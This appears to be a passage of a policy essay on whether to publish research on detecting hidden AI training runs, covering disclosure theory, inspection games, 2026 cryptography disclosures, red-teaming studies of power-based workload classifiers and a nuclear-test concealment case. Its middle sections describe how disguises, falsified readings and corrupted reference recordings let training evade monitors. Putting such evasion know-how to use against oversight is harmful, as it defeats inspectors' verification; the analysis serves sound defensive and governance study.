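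Disclosure works well for flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers often install it automatically. Attackers may also already know about the flaws, which are plentiful and fairly easy to find. Disclosure would have worked badly for uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, because publishing a centrifuge design would have helped a country make a bomb but wouldn't have helped anyone build a better bunker.

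Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, but their main reason doesn't apply to detectors. They had in mind cases like a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. That fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch will change. An inspectorate, however, could probably update every copy of a workload classifier in a day, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's own criteria a flaw in a classifier is much like a flaw in other software.

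Researchers often defend publishing a risky result by saying that another team will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ignore this argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. This advice is unusually practical for verification research, because the field is small enough that its researchers could agree on a rule.

### Pits and cameras

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that both can be right, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

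| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The exact sensitivity of a government's satellites probably belongs in the military cell, since publishing it would help people who build hidden sites but do little for analysts. A weakness in a workload classifier belongs under information sharing, because both sides can use it. Partial disclosure makes the most sense for this kind of weakness. Researchers tell the people who will repair the detector and try not to tell anyone else.

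In a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire imagined a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well catch the first burglar, but not one who has heard about it. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't tell each other what they learned. Hackers, by contrast, can try repeatedly, learn from their attempts and post a way in online. The US military's computers were already receiving more than 10,000 attacks a month.

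One of Swire's examples was a program that freezes when somebody attacks it. Dave Aitel (2004) objected on a mailing list for security researchers that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program is running on somebody else's system.

If a classifier runs only on the inspectors' computers, a developer may have to risk a real training run to find out whether a disguise works, and may not learn that it failed until inspectors arrive. So the deployed classifier is worth withholding even after its design is public.

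In a comment on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire called surveillance "the one clear area" where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret. A burglar who falls into a pit knows where it is, but may never learn that a hidden camera exists even if he walks past it every night.

Detecting hidden training runs is a kind of surveillance, so Swire's theory favours more secrecy for detectors than for most software. But he also found that secrecy suits a military because it knows who its own people are and can order them to adopt a better defence. Disclosure does more good when there is no way to reach only friendly defenders. A national regulator resembles a military in this respect, but an international inspectorate probably wouldn't, because the governments it inspected would also supply some of its staff and help to run it. Telling the inspectorate about a gap in detection could therefore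 alert a possible evader.

### Telling the repairers first

Software researchers usually practise partial disclosure by delaying publication. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, then tells the public once it is fixed or a deadline has passed. The deadline is meant to stop companies from ignoring the flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days a common limit. One of the students who copied GPT-2 told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay was often only about a month.

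There is some evidence that limiting disclosure reduces attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of their targets.

The period soon after disclosure seems to matter most. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a finding by Browne and colleagues that the total number of exploits grows roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, half of the first year's exploits happen in the first three months. A patch ready on the day of publication therefore prevents much more harm than one that arrives six months later.

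These findings apply only loosely to hidden training runs. Thousands of hackers may read about a software flaw, and many of them would never have found it themselves. Only a few developers could attempt a large hidden run, so the harm from publishing a gap in the detection method depends heavily on whether those developers would have found it anyway.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model with invented figures illustrates how much can depend on keeping a gap secret. Suppose a detector has one gap. It catches 95% of hidden runs if the evader doesn't know about the gap, and 10% if the evader does. After an imperfect repair, it catches 85%.

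If researchers publish the gap immediately, every evader will know about it while it is being repaired. If the repair takes a tenth of the period that matters, the average detection rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 85% = 77.5%.

If researchers keep the gap secret and nobody repairs it, the result depends on *q*, the chance that the evader finds the gap alone. The detection rate is then 95% − 85% × *q*. Publishing does better when *q* is above about 21%. With slower repairs, the evader has to be much more likely to find the gap before publishing is worthwhile:

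| Share of the period that the repair takes | Detection rate if researchers publish immediately | Publishing beats secrecy when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.5% | 21% |
| 25% | 66.3% | 34% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 56% |
| 75% | 28.8% | 78% |

A classifier that inspectors can retrain within days would be even better suited to publication than the case in the top row, with a break-even point of about 12%. A chip flaw that took four years to repair during a ten-year agreement would have a break-even point of 47%.

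In most cases, coordinated disclosure does better than both immediate publication and permanent secrecy. The detection rate is the same as under secrecy until the repair is ready, and 85% afterwards. In this model, coordinated disclosure is never worse than immediate publication, and it beats permanent secrecy when *q* is above about 12%, however long the repair takes.

That result assumes that a private repair is as fast as a public one. If publication attracts outside help, the public repair might take a tenth of the period while a small private team would need half. Publishing immediately is then better when *q* is above about 29%. Such a difference in speed could easily arise in verification research, which has few people to spare for private repairs.

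The averages also leave out timing. An evader who reads about a gap will try to use it before the repair is ready. If the period is two years and the repair takes a tenth of it, the repair is ready after 73 days, 27 days before a 100-day frontier run would finish. If the repair takes half the period, the gap stays open for a year, long enough to finish three such runs.

### Announcing the rule and hiding the draw

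Random sampling, as in compute accounting, doesn't have this problem, because an evader can't discover a choice that the inspectors haven't made yet.

An inspection game is a contest between an inspector with limited resources and somebody who may be cheating. Game theorists began studying these games in the 1960s with arms control in mind. A cheat who knows that the inspector comes every Monday will cheat on Tuesday, but knowing that the inspector picks days at random doesn't tell the cheat which days are safe.

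Suppose a site gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating benefits the site on average only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, so *p* must be below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, the site loses on average by cheating whenever the chance of detection is above 10%.

The inspector loses nothing by announcing *p* and may benefit. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can gain by committing publicly to a random plan, because the other side then has a clear reason to comply. Anti-doping agencies similarly publish the list of banned substances but test athletes without warning.

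Random checks can be effective together even if each one is weak. Suppose inspectors make 60 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of catching a violation. The chance that all 60 miss it is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the inspectors catch it about 95% of the time. With 30 checks, they would catch it about 79% of the time. If the site's operators knew the dates in advance, they could stop cheating on those days, and the checks would be almost useless.

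The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the checks are independent, because a disguise that fools a power meter today will probably fool it tomorrow. If there is a 30% chance that the site has a disguise that works every time, the 60 checks catch the violation only about 67% of the time, and no number of checks would get above 70%. A secret draw stops a site from cheating between checks, but it doesn't make up for a detector that can be fooled.

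The draw also only needs to stay secret until the check. Swire similarly pointed out that last week's map of the pits is useless if the owner keeps filling in old ones and digging new ones at random. Inspectors could therefore publish each draw afterwards, so that outsiders could confirm it was random. They could also give the site a hash of the draw in advance, to prove that they hadn't changed it later. They would have to add a long random number to the draw before hashing it, or the site could work out the draw by hashing every possible one until it found a match.

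### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI companies have recently had to make similar choices about cryptography, because their models have become good at finding flaws in the mathematics that protects the internet.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic could publish the attack openly because it affected no production system. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards competition the next day, which in the model's terms is a repair time of one day.

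Anthropic was more careful with its results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two new standards meant to resist quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the company showed the results privately to several cryptographers before publishing them on 30 November. An independent panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, then concluded that the attack would take more computation than known attacks.

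The companies withheld much more in December. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. But they did publish the remedy, which is to move to the post-quantum standards, and said they would move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Earlier that week, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

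So the companies withheld more when more people depended on the broken cryptography and the repair would take longer, which is roughly what the model recommends. The episode also shows how hard it is to withhold only part of a finding. The joint statement ruled out the post-quantum standards, and Google and Mozilla had announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older standard. Anybody searching for the weaknesses now has a better idea of where to look. Similarly, an inspectorate that suddenly replaced one type of power meter would give evaders a hint about its flaws.

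Part of the November disclosure got out early. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title on 29 November. He hadn't added a random number to the title before hashing it, and by the next morning somebody had worked out the title.

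In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She called responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing the research, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point that discoveries may spread is still sound.

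The US government apparently wanted the companies to do more than withhold results. According to an Axios article reposted on the forum LessWrong (interstice, 2026), the administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

Theft is a bigger problem for verification researchers than for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have large security teams. Two people studying power signals probably keep their unpublished files on ordinary computers, and hackers working for a capable state could probably read the details the researchers withheld.

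Cryptographers also had a replacement ready, which verification researchers lack. The US standards agency NIST had finalised three post-quantum standards in 2024, so the companies could tell everybody what to switch to without describing what was broken. If somebody found a serious flaw in the security features of current AI chips, there would be no better chip ready to replace them.

### Who would decide

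So far, verification researchers seem to have decided for themselves how much to publish. The two classifier teams may have been right to release their code and recordings, but a researcher who has just finished a paper isn't the most impartial judge of whether to publish all of it.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group is the closest existing model. Its 21 members advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break, communicate with the people affected and prepare for future breaks. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the group's website doesn't specify how it chooses cases, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. The group was also new. According to Knodel, its website appeared before its first statement and fed rumours that somebody had broken encryption.

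One of its members, Chris Peikert, has asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Verification researchers should also report the disguises that fail. If they published only the ones that worked, detectors would look worse than they are, and evaders would not learn how often disguises fail.

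No equivalent group for verification research is well known, though a government could be running one quietly. Such a group would have to decide whom to tell first about a flaw, which is rarely a problem for software researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in a browser or an Nvidia chip can tell the company that makes it. But there is nobody obvious to tell about a weakness in a method that inspectors would use under a future treaty, because the inspectorate doesn't exist. Telling a government is risky because any government that signs the treaty may also want to evade it.

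The NSA has the expertise to judge such findings, and the cryptography episode suggests that it would want to. Swire warned in his 2001 draft that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, since they face no market test. China would also have little reason to trust a detector if an American intelligence agency held a record of its known faults.

An independent group with members from several countries would be easier to trust, but it would need people whom both sides accept. The cryptographers' group has members in the United States, Europe and Singapore, but none who lists an affiliation in mainland China. An independent group would also need a publication deadline, so that neither side could keep a useful gap open by asking for more time. Its files would list every unrepaired weakness in every detector, so it would be one of the first places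 a government planning to cheat would try to break into.

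## How much an evader gains from knowing the detector

A file of unrepaired weaknesses is worth stealing only if it would help somebody hide a training run. Several researchers tested detectors in 2026 by trying to defeat them, and their results give some idea of how much such knowledge helps. They used different instruments and counted different things, so a higher percentage in one study doesn't mean a better detector. For instance, the 98.2% that Rahman and Tajdari reported is the share of 30-second periods that their classifier labelled correctly, not the chance of catching a disguised run, and 70% of their runs involved no disguise.

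### How a classifier learns to recognise training

Researchers build a workload classifier from labeled examples rather than a written definition of training. They run jobs whose type they know, record measurements of each one and label the recordings. A program then looks for patterns that separate the labels. Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a recording, such as whether the power draw varied by more than a certain amount. Their forest had 400 trees and could test 166 quantities, all calculated from the nine readings that each chip reports.

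Their examples were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained on such examples may misclassify a training run with an unfamiliar disguise, or honest work of an unfamiliar kind.

Training leaves a physical trace because it takes about three times the computation of inference and repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and parameter update, each of which draws power differently. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update stands out most, probably because the chip does little arithmetic while it waits for memory. Inference has no update phase.

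The pattern over time matters because other jobs can look like training in a snapshot. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 101 of 286 non-training jobs on an H100 had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training.

The classifier also flagged about 3% of the periods that contained no training. If these errors were spread evenly across chips, a site running only inference on 10,000 chips would have about 300 flagged at any moment. A regulator could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

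### Five rounds of red-teaming

Rahman and Tajdari then worked in rounds. In each one, they invented disguises aimed at weaknesses in the current classifier and then hardened it by retraining it with recordings of those disguises. To estimate how well it would detect a disguise that no regulator had seen, they retrained it with one family of disguises left out and tested it on that family. The table gives the share of disguised training that each version detected.

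| Round | Classifier from before the round | Retrained, with examples of the disguise | Retrained, without examples of the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

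New disguises often got past the existing classifier, but retraining it on examples of them stopped them completely. Retraining also made the classifier better at catching disguises it had no examples of, until the fifth round, when the evader could study its inner workings.

The average detection rate for unseen disguises was 95.2% across the 18 families that Rahman and Tajdari designed without full knowledge of the detector, and 92.2% across all 20. But an evader wouldn't choose a disguise at random. Five of the 20 families escaped detection more than 10% of the time, and the best one escaped 57% of the time.

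The added benefit of full knowledge is harder to estimate. The most successful family of disguises from the first four rounds held the retrained classifier to 59%, compared with 43% for the most successful one from the fifth. This 16-point difference is a rough guide at best, because the 43% is an average of only three variants. The evaders in the earlier rounds also knew something about the classifier, since the people who designed the disguises had built it. A proper comparison, which none of these studies made, would give two equally skilled teams the same amount of time and let only one of them see the classifier.

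Full knowledge helped much more against the exact version the evader had studied. Detection of some disguises fell to 6%. Retraining on other full-knowledge disguises raised the average for the worst family to 43%. An inspectorate can retrain this way only if its staff have thought of similar disguises or read about them. A developer who invents a disguise and keeps it secret may therefore face a classifier that hasn't been retrained this way.

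Even if the classifier catches only 43% of 30-second periods of training, it can still expose a long run, because a day contains 2,880 such periods. It would flag about 1,240 of them on a chip that trained all day and, with a 3% false-alarm rate, about 90 on a chip doing only honest work. An inspector would notice the difference. This reasoning fails if some honest work constantly sets off the alarm, or if the classifier never flags a particular disguised run. Both happened in later experiments with other detectors.

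Inspectors who keep the readings can also check them again with a retrained classifier. Nine readings a second from each of 10,000 chips come to about 2.8 trillion a year, which would fit on a few hard disks. Inspectors could therefore detect a training run a year after its disguise had worked, although the model would already exist by then.

The most encouraging result for detecting large runs comes from tests on several chips. Rahman and Tajdari tried four families of disguise on machines with up to eight chips, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training even when it was retrained without examples of the disguise. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, which gives the classifier more evidence. But all four families date from the fourth round, before the evader could look inside the classifier.

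All these figures assume genuine readings. An evader who owns the data centre could falsify the readings today, and hardening a classifier would not prevent that.

An independent instrument can help detect disguised jobs. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into an ordinary smart plug and compared the power drawn at the wall with the power the chip reported. The wall reading was 68 to 80 watts higher for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. It was 180 to 230 watts higher for four of the disguise families, which made the chip's readings less suspicious but made the rest of the computer work harder.

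### A probe outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem of false readings by measuring the current in a chip's power cables with their own probe. They took ten million samples a second, but accuracy stayed above 92% when they cut the rate to as little as 1/256 of that. Much simpler equipment might therefore be enough.

Red-teaming helped even against disguises missing from the detector's training data. A version trained only on ordinary work caught the hardest disguise 30% to 74% of the time, depending on the AI model. Adding recordings of the other three disguises to the training data raised that to 48% to 88%. Two of those three sometimes escaped the original version but hardly ever escaped the retrained one.

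The extra rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but that figure deserves less weight than the others. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing how that disguise had escaped detection, so the figure shows that they could repair a known gap. They set the rule to cause no new false alarms on one set of recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back for testing.

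That disguise corresponds to the one that did best in Rahman and Tajdari's final round, which Gargiulo and Kulp had read about. It also did best against Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, although the two detectors measure different things and run at very different speeds. The evader's detailed knowledge of the first classifier went out of date as soon as Rahman and Tajdari retrained it, but the general idea for the disguise carried over to a different detector. An evader may therefore gain more from reading which disguise worked than from having a copy of the detector. Publication also helped the defenders, because Gargiulo and Kulp knew which disguise to test and wrote a rule against it.

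Rahman and Tajdari didn't measure how much their disguises would slow an evader down, but Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown for four AI models. The disguise that was hardest to detect reduced training speed by 34% to 69% and made the training less flexible. The disguise that slowed training least was sometimes one that the detector nearly always caught.

### What energy can prove

Rahman and Tajdari regard energy as the constraint that an evader can never remove. A developer can spread the extra work of training over a longer period or do less training, but the work always uses energy. They are right about the physics, but the constraint is less useful for catching evaders because inspectors don't know how much data the chips have processed. From total energy alone, inspectors can't tell whether the chips trained on a million words or ran inference on about three million.

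Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work could hide behind an honest-looking energy bill. The operator declares some permitted work, and a trusted meter records the total energy. The energy that one operation takes isn't fixed, and the operator controls much of what determines it. The declared work could therefore plausibly have used a range of amounts, and inspectors have to accept any total up to the top of that range. In simplified form:

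hidden work that inspectors can't rule out = (highest plausible energy − lowest possible energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the limit on hidden work as a fraction of all the work that the chips could do in the declared form. In measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip, the limit was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed one because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than others, so a chip may do more hidden operations than declared ones. An evader might not reach this limit, but the researchers hid a fraction of at least 0.41.

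The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions considered, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work. If the same fractions held for a site with 10,000 H100s, a limit of 0.41 would leave room for about 36 million chip-hours over a year, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP at the chip's top rated speed. A limit of 0.059 would leave about 5 million, too few for one such run but enough for three runs of 10^25. Energy measurements are therefore much more useful as a supplement to compute accounting than as a replacement for it.

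### A detector that the evader may study

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same three researchers, looks for a rhythm in a site's power use and ignores the total. In a large training run, all the chips compute and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls at regular intervals. Inference has no regular rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. The researchers adapted a sonar technique that can follow the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method needs one meter for the whole site, outside the operator's control, that takes at least two readings a second.

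This study assumed from the start that the operator would know the program, its settings, its alarm threshold and the type of meter, but not the random noise in the readings. Of these studies, it comes closest to Kerckhoffs's principle and to the critic's view that inspectors should assume by default that an evader has full knowledge of the detector. All its power data came from a simulation.

The program caught at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data when the operator did not try to hide. The researchers then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all, and in 43 of them the program still caught at least 95%. Without slowing its training, the same operator could hide 88% of its five-minute periods from simpler programs, which look for a rhythm at a fixed speed. Knowing the detector therefore helped the operator greatly against the simpler programs, but most disguises gained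 it almost nothing against the better one.

The strongest form of one disguise still hid 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, though, the program detected 87% of runs disguised this way, at a threshold that would wrongly flag about one honest site in a thousand. A day of data helps because a faint rhythm that appears slightly more often than it would by chance becomes easier to detect as the data accumulates.

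Watching for longer wouldn't raise the 87% detection rate much. Of 200 simulated runs, 26 went undetected for the whole day, and for 25 of those the evidence wasn't accumulating at all. An operator who could predict that its run would be one of those 25 could train for months without giving inspectors more chances to detect it.

The disguise didn't slow the chips, but it made training less efficient, so the developer needed more computation to reach the same quality. In a small experiment with a real model, the strongest form of the disguise required 93% more computation and a weaker form 267% more. Tuning the training settings to suit the strongest form reduced its increase to 81%. On 10,000 H100s at top rated speed, a 93% increase would lengthen a 58-day run to 112 days.

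In Gargiulo and Kulp's results, a disguise slows the chip, so it needs longer to process the same data. The operator in the simulation processes data at full speed but needs 1.9 to 3.7 times as much of it. Both effects make a hidden run longer or larger, but nobody has measured how much longer or larger it would be if one disguise had to evade both instruments at once.

### Detection without examples of evasion

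A classifier can only be hardened with disguises that somebody has invented, so the people who improve classifiers also have to work out how to hide training. Scher and Thiergart described an alternative in 2024, which Kimpson (2026) tested in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what a chip will do, and inspectors record the current it draws as it runs. A program learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. The program needs no examples of disguises, or even of AI training.

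Kimpson used an isolation forest, which randomly splits a collection of recordings until each one is alone. An unusual recording takes fewer splits to isolate than a typical one. The declared work consisted of two kinds of inference and leaving the chip idle. Kimpson set the alarm level so that about 5% of separate recordings of declared work would exceed it.

The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training on a single H200 chip, across five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor for a day that included 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. It caught all 188, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A conventional classifier also caught all 188, but it had examples of training from that same chip, which inspectors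 wouldn't normally have.

This partly separates detection research from evasion research. A team can build such a detector without writing any code that hides training, so its paper gives an evader less to copy. The evader's task is also harder, because hidden training has to look like one of the jobs the operator declared, whereas to evade a classifier it only has to not look like training. But Kimpson didn't test an evader who had adapted a disguise to this detector, and left out the disguise that had done best in both earlier classifier studies. The hidden run that looked most like declared work had a lowest score of 0.658, only slightly above the alarm level of 0.629.

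An alarm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, either. The monitor was in alarm more than 99% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. Inspectors would have to investigate every departure from the declaration, including honest mistakes.

The weak point is the set of recordings that define declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. These recordings have to come from the operator's own chips. If inspectors forget to record an idle chip, the monitor raises an alarm almost whenever the chip is idle. This makes the monitor useless but the mistake obvious, which Kimpson calls a loud failure.

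A silent failure is much worse. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference, training becomes part of what the program treats as normal. If the training gets into the recordings that set the alarm level, the level rises until hidden training falls below it. In both cases the monitor misses the training without raising more false alarms, so nothing looks wrong. In one of Kimpson's tests, about a minute and a half of training in half an hour of recordings hid the most difficult run completely.

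Honest inspectors can also cause a silent failure. In one test, Kimpson left idle recordings out of the program's examples but included them in the recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

Inspectors can look for silent failures by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This would expose the honest mistake, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It wouldn't expose the corrupted alarm level, because undisguised training still set off the alarm more than 99% of the time while the hidden run did not. The test has to closely resemble the hidden run, so somebody still has to invent disguises. Inspectors could keep these private, because the detector doesn't require them.

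The remedy for a corrupted reference is to witness the recording and make sure no training takes place during it. One session isn't enough, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on new recordings. The version trained without disguised examples missed one of three hidden runs entirely. The hardened version caught all three, but it labelled every period of one permitted task, processing users' prompts, as training. Some of these errors may come from the rebuilding, since Kimpson's copies were less accurate than the originals on the original recordings (91% against 97%). Still, a regulator using the hardened version might have constantly accused honest companies. Kimpson found this within three months of the original paper, and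 could do so because its recordings were public.

### From one chip to a data centre

None of these experiments used measurements from a working data centre. They also reported the evader's costs unevenly.

| Study | Where the measurements came from | What a detection rate counts | Cost to the evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Single machines with one to eight chips | Short periods of a run | Not measured |
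| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip | Five-second recordings | 28–69% loss of training speed |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated site | Five-minute periods, and whole runs after a day | 81–267% more computation |
| Kimpson | One chip | Five-second periods, and hidden episodes | Not measured |

Tests on one chip may understate how visible a large run is. On a single A100, the repeating cycle of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because one chip never pauses to exchange results with others. When thousands of chips pause together, the whole site's power draw drops.

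Other differences favour the evader. A meter for the whole site measures many jobs together, and some legitimate jobs also produce regular patterns. A company that serves many AI models would also have to declare and record every kind of work it does, whereas Kimpson's declared work came from one model with 168 million parameters. Nobody has measured how long this recording would take, or how often the company would have to repeat it when its products changed.

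The experiments were also short. Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs averaged about five minutes of chip time each, while a frontier run takes about 100 days. Over months, operators replace faulty hardware and update software, which could cause false alarms in a detector that worked well in short tests.

A government could also try much harder than these researchers did. Rahman and Tajdari built all their disguises with standard AI software and didn't test disguises written in low-level code for the chip. They stopped after one round in which the evader fully knew the detector, and say more such rounds are needed to learn whether detectors gradually become resistant or whether an informed evader can always win by using enough extra resources. A government could run dozens of rounds in private.

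A government could also accept the overhead more easily, by building a second site or waiting another two months. The measured overhead is therefore better evidence of which companies would give up than of which governments would.

Better evidence would require power recordings of large sites during known training and inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that measurements at that scale are proprietary and that its researchers don't yet have the equipment for their planned experiment on many chips. Most of the companies that could supply the data are ones the detectors would monitor.

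## Whether evaders would learn the same things anyway

The companies that detectors would monitor already have the chips, the power readings and the engineers to run their own experiments. A paper on detection helps them only if they learn something from it that they wouldn't have found alone, or learn it sooner. In the simple model of publishing and secrecy, the break-even chance that an evader finds a gap alone ranged from 21% to 78%, and nobody has measured the real chance for detectors of training runs. In two well-documented episodes in the history of nuclear testing, one government told another something about its detectors.

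### India, 1995 to 1998

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, surprising American intelligence. It didn't test again for 24 years, although *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) says it came close several times.

One of those times was late 1995, when US satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert. Burr (2013) published some of the officials' emails from those weeks for the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. The analysts saw cables change shape and position from one photograph to the next, and one called the pictures "clear as mud". The activity was worrying enough that the State Department prepared a protest on 10 December. Within days the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and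 warned that a test would "backfire" against India. President Clinton telephoned Rao, who said that India would act "responsibly". On 15 December the New York Times reported that the United States suspected India of preparing a test.

India didn't test at the time. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), an analysis for the US Congress, reports that many observers credited the protest. But the State Department's intelligence bureau judged in January 1996 that Rao was probably letting his scientists prepare for a test without authorising one. If so, the photograph did not reverse a decision to test, and the benefit of Wisner's showing it is about as uncertain as the harm.

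In March 1998 a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist BJP took office in India. The BJP had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", but its leaders told American officials that they were reviewing security policy and were unlikely to do anything sudden. India exploded three nuclear devices on 11 May and announced two more on 13 May. American intelligence had given no warning.

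India had hidden its preparations much better than in 1995. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, attributes this to Wisner's photograph, which he says gave the Indian government an excellent understanding of the signs American image analysts looked for. Three months after the tests, Best wrote more cautiously that the protest "may have" given India some insight into American capabilities. Burr says India learned from 1995 and from other earlier episodes. Clark's article relies heavily on press reports, including one about a feature film on the tests, so his more confident claim deserves little more weight than Best's.

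India would have known a good deal without the photograph. Rao's government would still have learned from a protest without a picture that the Americans were watching Pokhran and had recognised what they saw, and the New York Times made this public. India had been launching its own imaging satellites since 1988, so it had people who understood what a camera in orbit can see. The 1998 operation, as Clark describes it, also guarded against informants and intercepted messages, and a satellite photograph could have taught India very little about those. Beyond this, the photograph probably showed India only how sharp the American pictures were and what had caught the analysts' attention.

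The surprise also had many causes unrelated to what India knew. The satellites watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, according to Best. Analysts thought testing would be irrational for India, so they discounted the manifesto. A CIA paper of 13 April 1998 suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. Some specialists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had believed for years that India's scientists knew their programme wasn't ready and wouldn't push for a test.

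David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who led the official review, also found that the United States was collecting far more images than its analysts could examine. Burr writes that satellite images could have given early warning in 1998 but that nobody analysed them in time. If Burr is right, the concealment was incomplete, and more analysts might have overcome it.

The 1974 failure supports the same conclusion, because the United States missed that Indian test long before Wisner showed anybody a photograph. Richelson found the official explanations of the two failures strikingly similar. The review of the 1974 failure blamed the low priority that agencies gave to India and poor communication between agencies. A follow-up in January 1975 recommended making sure that somebody examined the images that analysts asked for.

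The Indian case supports a fairly modest claim, that showing a suspect the evidence from its own site can help it hide the next time. Publishing research is quite different. Wisner showed real output from a working detector to the one government with an immediate use for it, and nobody who saw the photograph was going to improve the satellites. Rahman and Tajdari's paper describes a prototype that no inspectorate uses, and its readers include the people most likely to fix the prototype's flaws.

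The closer parallel is an inspectorate that accuses a data centre of hidden training. When Wisner protested, according to Clark, the Indians demanded to know why the United States thought they were about to test. A data-centre operator would also ask for the evidence. If the inspectors show which readings revealed the training, the operator learns what to hide, and if they don't, other governments have to take the accusation on trust. Inspectors could limit what the operator learns by showing evidence from one detector and not disclosing the others. But the problem would arise even if no researcher published a paper on detection.

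### The muffled explosion

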